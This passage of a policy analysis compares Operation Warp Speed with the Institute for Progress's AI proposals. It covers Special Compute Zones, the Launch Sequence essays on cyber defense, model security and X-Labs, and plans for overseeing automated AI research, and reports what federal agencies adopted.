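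But the calculation assumes that the wells will perform as expected and that someone will pay for them. The geothermal company Fervo's pilot produced 3.5 megawatts, and a single cluster would need more than 1,400 times that. If each unit produced only half of what IFP expects, the cluster would need 3,000 wells, still a small fraction of what the industry has drilled. The larger risk is that investors won't pay for hundreds of units before anyone has shown that the technology works at scale. This is the problem in the proposal most like the one Warp Speed solved, and the government could respond the same way, by backing several competing designs and agreeing to buy the power.

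### How far the comparison holds

Most of the plan resembles what D'Souza and colleagues call an infrastructure mission, because data centers, gas turbines and transmission lines are existing technologies. IFP compares the plan's scale to Apollo, an innovation mission, and to the interstate highways, an infrastructure mission. Geothermal plants and small reactors would involve more invention, but IFP expects gas to supply much of the power in the near term.

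The plan also does poorly on one of their five tests, which is whether the commercial market is inadequate. In 2020, vaccine makers stood to earn far less than early doses were worth to the world, but AI companies expect large profits and have plenty of money. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write that the largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. That is more than 30 times the $20 billion that GAO counted for Warp Speed by March 2021. The case for federal help therefore rests on two narrower problems: companies can't remove permitting delays by themselves, and security benefits the public more than the company paying for it.

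Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated what delay costs. They modeled a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over twelve years of operation, counting construction, chips, power, taxes and revenue. In the United States, such a center would be worth about $10 billion over its life. They then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
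| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with 60 percent passed on to buyers | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a fully running center earns nearly $200 million a month, and money that arrives later is worth less. The exact figures are uncertain and sensitive to demand. The model assumes that companies initially pay $10 an hour for each chip and use 70 percent of capacity. If revenue were 5 percent higher, the center's value would rise by 8.5 percent, more than the 5.5 percent lost to a year's delay.

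Phillips-Robins and colleagues support IFP's view that speed is the most valuable thing a government can offer, but their examples show that companies can sometimes build quickly without a federal zone. They estimate that generating power on site can save a year or more compared with waiting for the grid. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, received its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying, and its first phase had power after 13 months. A company that can build that quickly in Texas has little reason to accept expensive security conditions in return for a federal permit. IFP's bargain becomes more attractive as turbines, grid connections and willing communities become harder to find.

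The Carnegie paper is also more cautious than IFP about government intervention. It opposes subsidies for such a profitable industry and warns that using the Defense Production Act to allocate scarce parts could go wrong because the technology changes so fast. It does support faster reviews for projects that meet public conditions, such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades. IFP proposes the same kind of trade but asks different things of the companies.

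### Opposition from communities and environmental groups

Many people oppose having these data centers nearby because they worry about higher electricity bills, water use and pollution. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new ones, and that a gas plant Google is building for a Texas data center could emit more carbon dioxide each year than San Francisco. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group, wants an 18-month national pause while governments write rules on pollution, cost and transparency. The two counties around Oak Ridge, Tennessee, have adopted two-year moratoriums, but these do not bind the city.

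IFP responds to environmental concerns with the same point D'Souza made, that NEPA requires a process but no particular outcome. Laws that limit pollution would still apply. This is a reasonable defense of the narrow exclusions for design work and purchasing. It doesn't cover the rest of the plan, because the Endangered Species Act does set limits, and Fist and Datta also suggest that the federal government could override state environmental rules and local zoning if necessary. Parts of the proposal would remove requirements altogether, whereas Warp Speed kept the FDA's requirement for large trials.

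IFP also favors federal land because local governments have less control there. In an editor's note to Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, IFP adds that the government owns huge unused tracts, often with little ecological value, and that building on them would put a single authority in charge of siting and permits. This would save time but would not address complaints about electricity bills or air pollution, which affect people well beyond the site.

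### What the government adopted

President Biden issued an order on AI infrastructure in January 2025, shortly before IFP published its proposal. The order opened federal land to AI data centers and set some security requirements. IFP welcomed it but argued that it did too little about permits and equipment shortages, required clean power when gas would be necessary for years, and set security rules that were too weak.

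The Trump administration rescinded that order. In July 2025 it issued an AI Action Plan and a separate order on data center permits, which dropped the clean energy rules and streamlined reviews, according to RCR Wireless' *US DoE selects four federal sites for AI DC projects*. These changes partly addressed IFP's first two complaints.

The administration did less on security. Dean Ball, who led the drafting of the Action Plan and then left the White House, told Statecraft that the plan's provisions on data center security covered facilities working under contract to the military or intelligence agencies. They did not regulate private data centers, where companies train most of their models. The plan was also a set of recommendations that did not bind agencies.

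Ball knew about IFP's bargain and explained that he had played down federal land because he did not think a shortage of land was slowing construction. He also distrusted conditions that were "just text on a lease," since a government landlord could later demand almost anything. IFP replied that federal land is useful because it brings permitting under one authority. That answers his first point but not his second, since a company might welcome security conditions from one administration and still worry about what the next would add.

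The Department of Energy nevertheless went ahead on its own land, choosing sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina in July 2025 and describing the effort as "the next Manhattan Project." By October it had asked companies for proposals at three of them, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). The Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) reports that officials hoped to speed up AI development and overcome local opposition.

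The largest project is at a fifth site, a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, announced a 10-gigawatt campus there in March 2026, and OpenAI agreed in August to lease about 8 gigawatts of it. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, reports that OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the rest by 2032. SB Energy plans more than 9 gigawatts of gas generation, and OpenAI says SB Energy will pay for the grid upgrades. Steffen (2026), in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*, reports that an assistant energy secretary was still promoting the campus in October as potentially the world's largest data center.

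At a similar site in Paducah, Kentucky, the investment firm Brookfield plans a 1.8-gigawatt campus. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected completion date. In South Carolina, the department chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at the Savannah River Site, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). At Oak Ridge, it turned down every proposal for the time being to concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky. Pounds reported in late August that the department had not yet completed and signed the lease at either site.

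These plans are far larger than the running clusters that Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe. Stargate Abilene was using more than 200 megawatts in December 2025. A data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had nearly 500 megawatts online within 18 months. The Indiana site's capacity is about five times that of the largest clusters when IFP wrote its proposal, but only a tenth of IFP's 5-gigawatt goal. These figures end in mid-2026, and both sites may have grown since.

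The security half of the bargain is much less evident. The clearest example is in Idaho, where the Department of Energy required companies to include a security plan in their proposals, as Statecraft noted in September 2025. The department's Paducah announcement covers jobs, electricity prices and cleanup but not protection from hackers. OpenAI's commitments in Ohio, as Forster describes them, concern local hiring, water, power costs and community grants. The leases could still include security terms. In Ohio, however, SB Energy's permit applications cover more than 1,000 acres of private land around the federal site, and OpenAI's first buildings may go there. If they do, the government will not be the landlord and could not use a lease to require better security.

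## AI for science and security in the Launch Sequence

In August 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP) published *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals for using AI to speed up science and strengthen security. It was IFP's next large AI project after its plan for Special Compute Zones, which dealt with where to build computers for AI. The collection began with 15 essays and has grown to 17, ten on science and seven on security.

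In the foreword to the Launch Sequence, Institute for Progress researchers Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Tim Hwang use Warp Speed as an example of defensive acceleration, which means speeding up a protective technology so that it arrives before a threat or soon after it. They describe two other ways the United States has steered a new technology. With nuclear weapons it chose nonproliferation. President Roosevelt classified all fission research in 1942, and the work moved into the Manhattan Project. With genetics it chose selective acceleration, paying for the Human Genome Project, which put gene sequences in the public domain and helped prevent broad patents on them.

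Fist, Burga and Hwang use the Manhattan Project as an example of locking a technology down, whereas Robert Kadlec had used it as a model for building quickly. The same precedent can therefore support very different policies.

They attribute Warp Speed's success to market-shaping, a whole-of-government strategy and streamlined regulation. These are three of the four features that D'Souza listed in 2023. They leave out the fourth, a clear commercial goal, which many AI projects lack. They also repeat IFP's overstated claim that the program developed a vaccine at more than ten times the normal speed.

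### Changing the order of inventions

The foreword mainly argues that the order in which AI capabilities arrive matters as much as which ones arrive. An AI system that can break into computers can also find and fix their weaknesses, and one that can help design a virus can also help detect an outbreak. How much harm the technology does could depend on whether attackers or defenders get a working tool first.

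Fist and his co-authors think governments can change the order in which AI capabilities arrive. AI improves fastest in fields with plenty of data and answers that are easy to check, so an agency can speed up the development of a useful capability by releasing a scientific dataset. They borrow much of this reasoning from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who called in 2023 for a broad research program on defensive technologies.

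The Launch Sequence argues that companies will not do enough of this work because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Nobody earns much by checking whether published studies hold up or by testing a treatment that no one can patent. Research on preventing AI misuse and loss of control made up about 2 percent of AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year.

The three acknowledge that the case for acceleration is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. Defenders can put new software to use quickly, but a dangerous virus could spread faster than anyone could deploy new vaccines or germ-killing lamps. For biology they therefore also want controls, such as requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. This complicates the comparison with Warp Speed, which was a vaccine program, because they don't trust acceleration to be enough in biology.

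They also warn against acting too early. Proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would have been extremely expensive in 2025, but better AI could make it affordable. In such cases they would fix slow government purchasing now but wait for better AI, whereas Warp Speed's leaders could not wait.

### Operation Patchlight

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote *Operation Patchlight* (2025) for the Institute for Progress. *Operation Patchlight* proposes using AI to find and fix weaknesses in the software that hospitals, banks and power grids depend on. Much of this software contains open-source code, which anyone can use and modify. The code's maintainers have little money, and the incentives favor attackers. A criminal can make millions from one ransomware attack, while the benefit of fixing shared code is spread over many users, each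 of whom can leave the work to someone else.

Brundage asks for $2.4 billion over three years, from some mix of government, philanthropy and industry. Of this, $1.4 billion would go to nonprofits that secure open-source code: $100 million for the rest of 2025, $300 million in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027. The nonprofits would run AI on the most important code, generate fixes and pay people to check them. The existing project he would build on has received only a few million dollars.

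The other $1 billion would fund quick grants to developers of AI tools for the small teams that protect critical infrastructure. AI companies would give defenders early access to new models and at least $1 billion a year in free or discounted AI for five years. Providing this AI would cost the companies much less than $1 billion a year, because they sell AI at a profit. In return, the government could offer faster approval of data center sites, much like IFP's permits-for-security bargain.

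Brundage calls the plan a moonshot and never mentions Warp Speed. Unlike that program, the plan relies almost entirely on push funding, with no prize or purchase commitment that would pay only for tools that work. He also sets no end point comparable to Warp Speed's goal of 300 million doses.

By Brundage's figures, hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment. A program could set a measurable goal of cutting that to a month. The long delay suggests that finding flaws is easier than getting fixes installed. If AI finds flaws faster than hospitals can install the fixes, the backlog will grow. Brundage proposes an AI assistant to help each administrator install fixes, but thousands of organizations would have to adopt it, whereas Warp Speed managed six vaccine projects.

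Two months earlier, the Institute for Progress' *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025), a filing to the White House science office, had recommended pull funding for a different security problem. It proposed prizes and advance market commitments for interpretability, the study of how AI models arrive at their outputs. Researchers disagree about which methods will work, and this approach would let them compete while the government paid only for success. But Clancy and colleagues later advised against advance market commitments when officials can't specify the solution. The idea could still work if defense and intelligence agencies can describe the tool they want precisely enough to test it.

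### A sprint toward Security Level 5

While Patchlight would use AI to protect other people's software, Sella Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress is about protecting the AI itself from theft, tampering and sabotage. Nevo helped write the RAND report that defined Security Level 5, its highest standard. He proposes a two- to three-year effort, led by the White House, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations. Elite government hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter to find weaknesses.

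Nevo doesn't name Warp Speed either, but his plan resembles it more closely than Patchlight does. Its goal is a published standard, it needs many agencies, and it addresses the same market failure as the Special Compute Zones. Nevo would also pay for security tools before anyone knows whether the country will need all of them, much as Warp Speed paid for at-risk manufacturing. The early steps are small prototypes, and the later ones include government-owned data centers costing tens of billions of dollars.

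### Project Glasswing and a call for more

In April 2026, without a federal mission, Anthropic did part of what Brundage had asked for. Through Project Glasswing, it let a small group of organizations use Mythos, its most capable hacking model, to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. OpenAI expanded its own program, which gives approved defenders different levels of access to its models.

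In *Beyond Glasswing*, an article for the national security publication Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that early access is only a start. They are not progress studies writers. Jam Kraprayoon works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank where Shaun Ee was previously a researcher. The two had proposed a coalition much like Glasswing in May 2025.

Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to the best AI models with a quarantine, which gains time but doesn't cure anyone. That time is short, because models that anyone can download have trailed the best ones by about eight months. They want the government to use the time for an "Operation Warp Speed, but for cyber defense."

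Officials would start by choosing whom to help first, such as water and energy utilities and the makers of widely shared software. AI companies, security firms and national laboratories would then turn general models into tools that utilities can use, and test them on simulated control systems before connecting them to real ones. A federal health research agency already runs a similar program for hospitals, with more than $40 million in funding. Finally, engineers would work inside organizations that can't afford their own experts. To attract developers, the government could commit to buying tools that meet set performance standards. This commitment, a form of pull funding, is the part of the plan most like Warp Speed.

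The comparison is weaker for delivery. A vaccine that passes its trials works in much the same way for most people, but hospitals and utilities must test each software fix against their own systems. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted airports around the world. Delivery was also one of Warp Speed's weaker points. Ee and Kraprayoon don't say what their program would cost or which agency would lead it.

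Glasswing complicates the claim that markets undersupply defenses, because Anthropic had its own reasons to help defenders and large technology companies had the staff to use that help. The claim is stronger for hospitals, ports and small utilities, which are unattractive customers for security companies and have few experts.

### Rapid grants and X-Labs

The foreword criticizes slow science funding. Researchers can wait up to 20 months for a grant, and lead scientists spend almost half their time on related paperwork. Fist, Burga and Hwang expect delays to become more harmful, because a scientist who directs a team of AI systems could lose many months' worth of research at today's pace for each month of waiting. They recommend that agencies use Other Transaction Authority, the flexible legal power used for many Warp Speed contracts, to make fast grants and fund whole institutions. Research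 done entirely on computers would also avoid many of the approvals that held up Fast Grants' clinical trials.

Caleb Watney's plan for funding institutions is the Institute for Progress' *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs*. He argues that ordinary grants suit one professor with a defined project, while AI research needs engineers, large datasets and expensive computers. The government would fund 25 independent labs at $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, and no more than 70 percent could renew. The program would take about 1 percent of the combined science budgets of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. It has four kinds of award:

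| Award | What it pays for | Goal defined in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| X01, Excellence | A strong team doing open-ended basic science | No |
| X02, Execution | A team removing a known obstacle, such as a missing dataset | Yes |
| X03, Experimentation | An organization that funds other people's early ideas | No |
| X04, Exploration | Planning for a new lab, at $1 million to $3 million | Only a plan for the lab |

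Azar's view that Warp Speed was about execution, not discovery, fits only X02. Watney describes X01 as a bet on people rather than projects, which is close to the opposite of ordering a product. He models it on research institutes such as Janelia and Arc and doesn't cite Warp Speed for it. Warp Speed, which relied on earlier basic research, is poor evidence for funding open-ended science, though such science may deserve the money.

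One of the collection's science projects fits the execution model well. Maxwell Tabarrok proposes a database of a million peptides, short chains of amino acids, to train AI to find new antibiotics. In a 2025 filing, IFP estimates the cost at $350 million over five years and describes the project as infrastructure that needs no breakthrough. One automated setup can make and test 8,000 peptides every two weeks, so reaching a million would take just under five years. Ten setups could do it in about six months. Adding setups would mean paying more to finish sooner, as Warp Speed did, although a database is still a long way from an approved drug.

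### What agencies have adopted

In May 2026, NSF announced $1.5 billion for X-Labs over ten years, using Other Transaction Authority. That averages $150 million a year, enough to run between 3 and 15 labs at Watney's proposed budgets. Watney's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding* originally described the labs as a way to speed up high-risk basic science. NSF pays teams as they reach milestones on specific scientific challenges, so its version is closest to X02, the part of his idea that most resembles Warp Speed.

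IFP probably influenced the program. NSF credits think tanks without naming any, and it first called the program Tech Labs, then switched to X-Labs, the name Watney used. Erwin Gianchandani, who headed the NSF directorate that runs the program, had also endorsed the Launch Sequence.

The program's first topics were scientific instruments and quantum systems. In September, NSF added AI for physical systems and two other topics. NSF's program page lists information sessions into January 2027 but no awards, so there are no results to judge yet.

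The White House has since endorsed the approach more broadly. In July 2026 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, recommended X-Labs and new units to study how agencies fund research, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026). He also called for more fast grants for exploratory projects, the American Educational Research Association notes in *OSTP Releases "Science: A New Golden Age" Report*. The news agency IANS reported in *White House unveils science funding overhaul* (2026) that he asked agencies to explore prizes and advance market commitments. In October, NSF said it was setting up an Office of Metascience to test new ways of reviewing and funding research.

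McKenzie (2026) reports in *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* that Kratsios's office thinks federal research is too concentrated at elite institutions. Faster grants may not change that, since a large fraction of Fast Grants' awards also went to top institutions.

The budget is a larger concern. According to Buntz (2026), in *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund 'generational breakthrough'*, NSF faced a proposed 55 percent cut to its core budget when it announced X-Labs, and its ordinary grantmaking had slowed dramatically. Watney meant X-Labs to complement ordinary grants. If a cut of that size took effect, the labs would instead be a small new program inside a shrinking agency, with far less money than Warp Speed had.

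### Preparing for automated AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. They warned that companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks. IFP responded in August with 23 recommendations. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) favor measures that would be useful even if the risks turn out to be small, because they are unsure how much automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be.

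Under their version of pacing, officials and companies would agree on danger thresholds in advance. If automated research crossed one, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power into safety research, defenses or products for customers.

The government lacks the institutions to do this, so much of the plan is about state capacity. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. The center would place staff inside AI companies and report directly to a senior official. Intelligence agencies would track Chinese AI research and look for undeclared data centers.

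The center would also help lead a consortium on verification, the technology for checking how someone else is using AI chips. For example, a meter on a data center's power supply might show whether its owner is training a new model or running an existing one. By optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on such methods. Fist and colleagues recommend prizes for problems with a clear test of success and direct funding for less well-defined ones, consistent with the advice of Clancy and colleagues.

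Fist and colleagues do not mention Warp Speed. They take their precedents from nuclear arms control, including Project Vela, an American research program for checking Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. These precedents suit the subject because an agreement to slow down depends on catching cheaters, and Warp Speed did not involve inspecting a rival. In the 2025 foreword's terms, this part of IFP's work has moved from defensive acceleration toward nonproliferation.

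Several of Warp Speed's methods remain in the plan. BARDA would promise to buy antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and Congress would pay to keep factories ready for the next pandemic. Several groups would work on verification at the same time in case some failed. The government would build a prototype data center at Security Level 4 or 5. RAND estimates that a small one would cost $37 million to $50 million and need no research breakthroughs.

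The list also includes Patchlight, now described as a more ambitious version of Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak. By then the government had its own early access program, which gives defenders 30 days to find and fix flaws before a model's release. Fist and colleagues estimated in August that Chinese organizations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026. That left about four months to prepare, compared with the seven months Warp Speed took from its announcement to the first doses.
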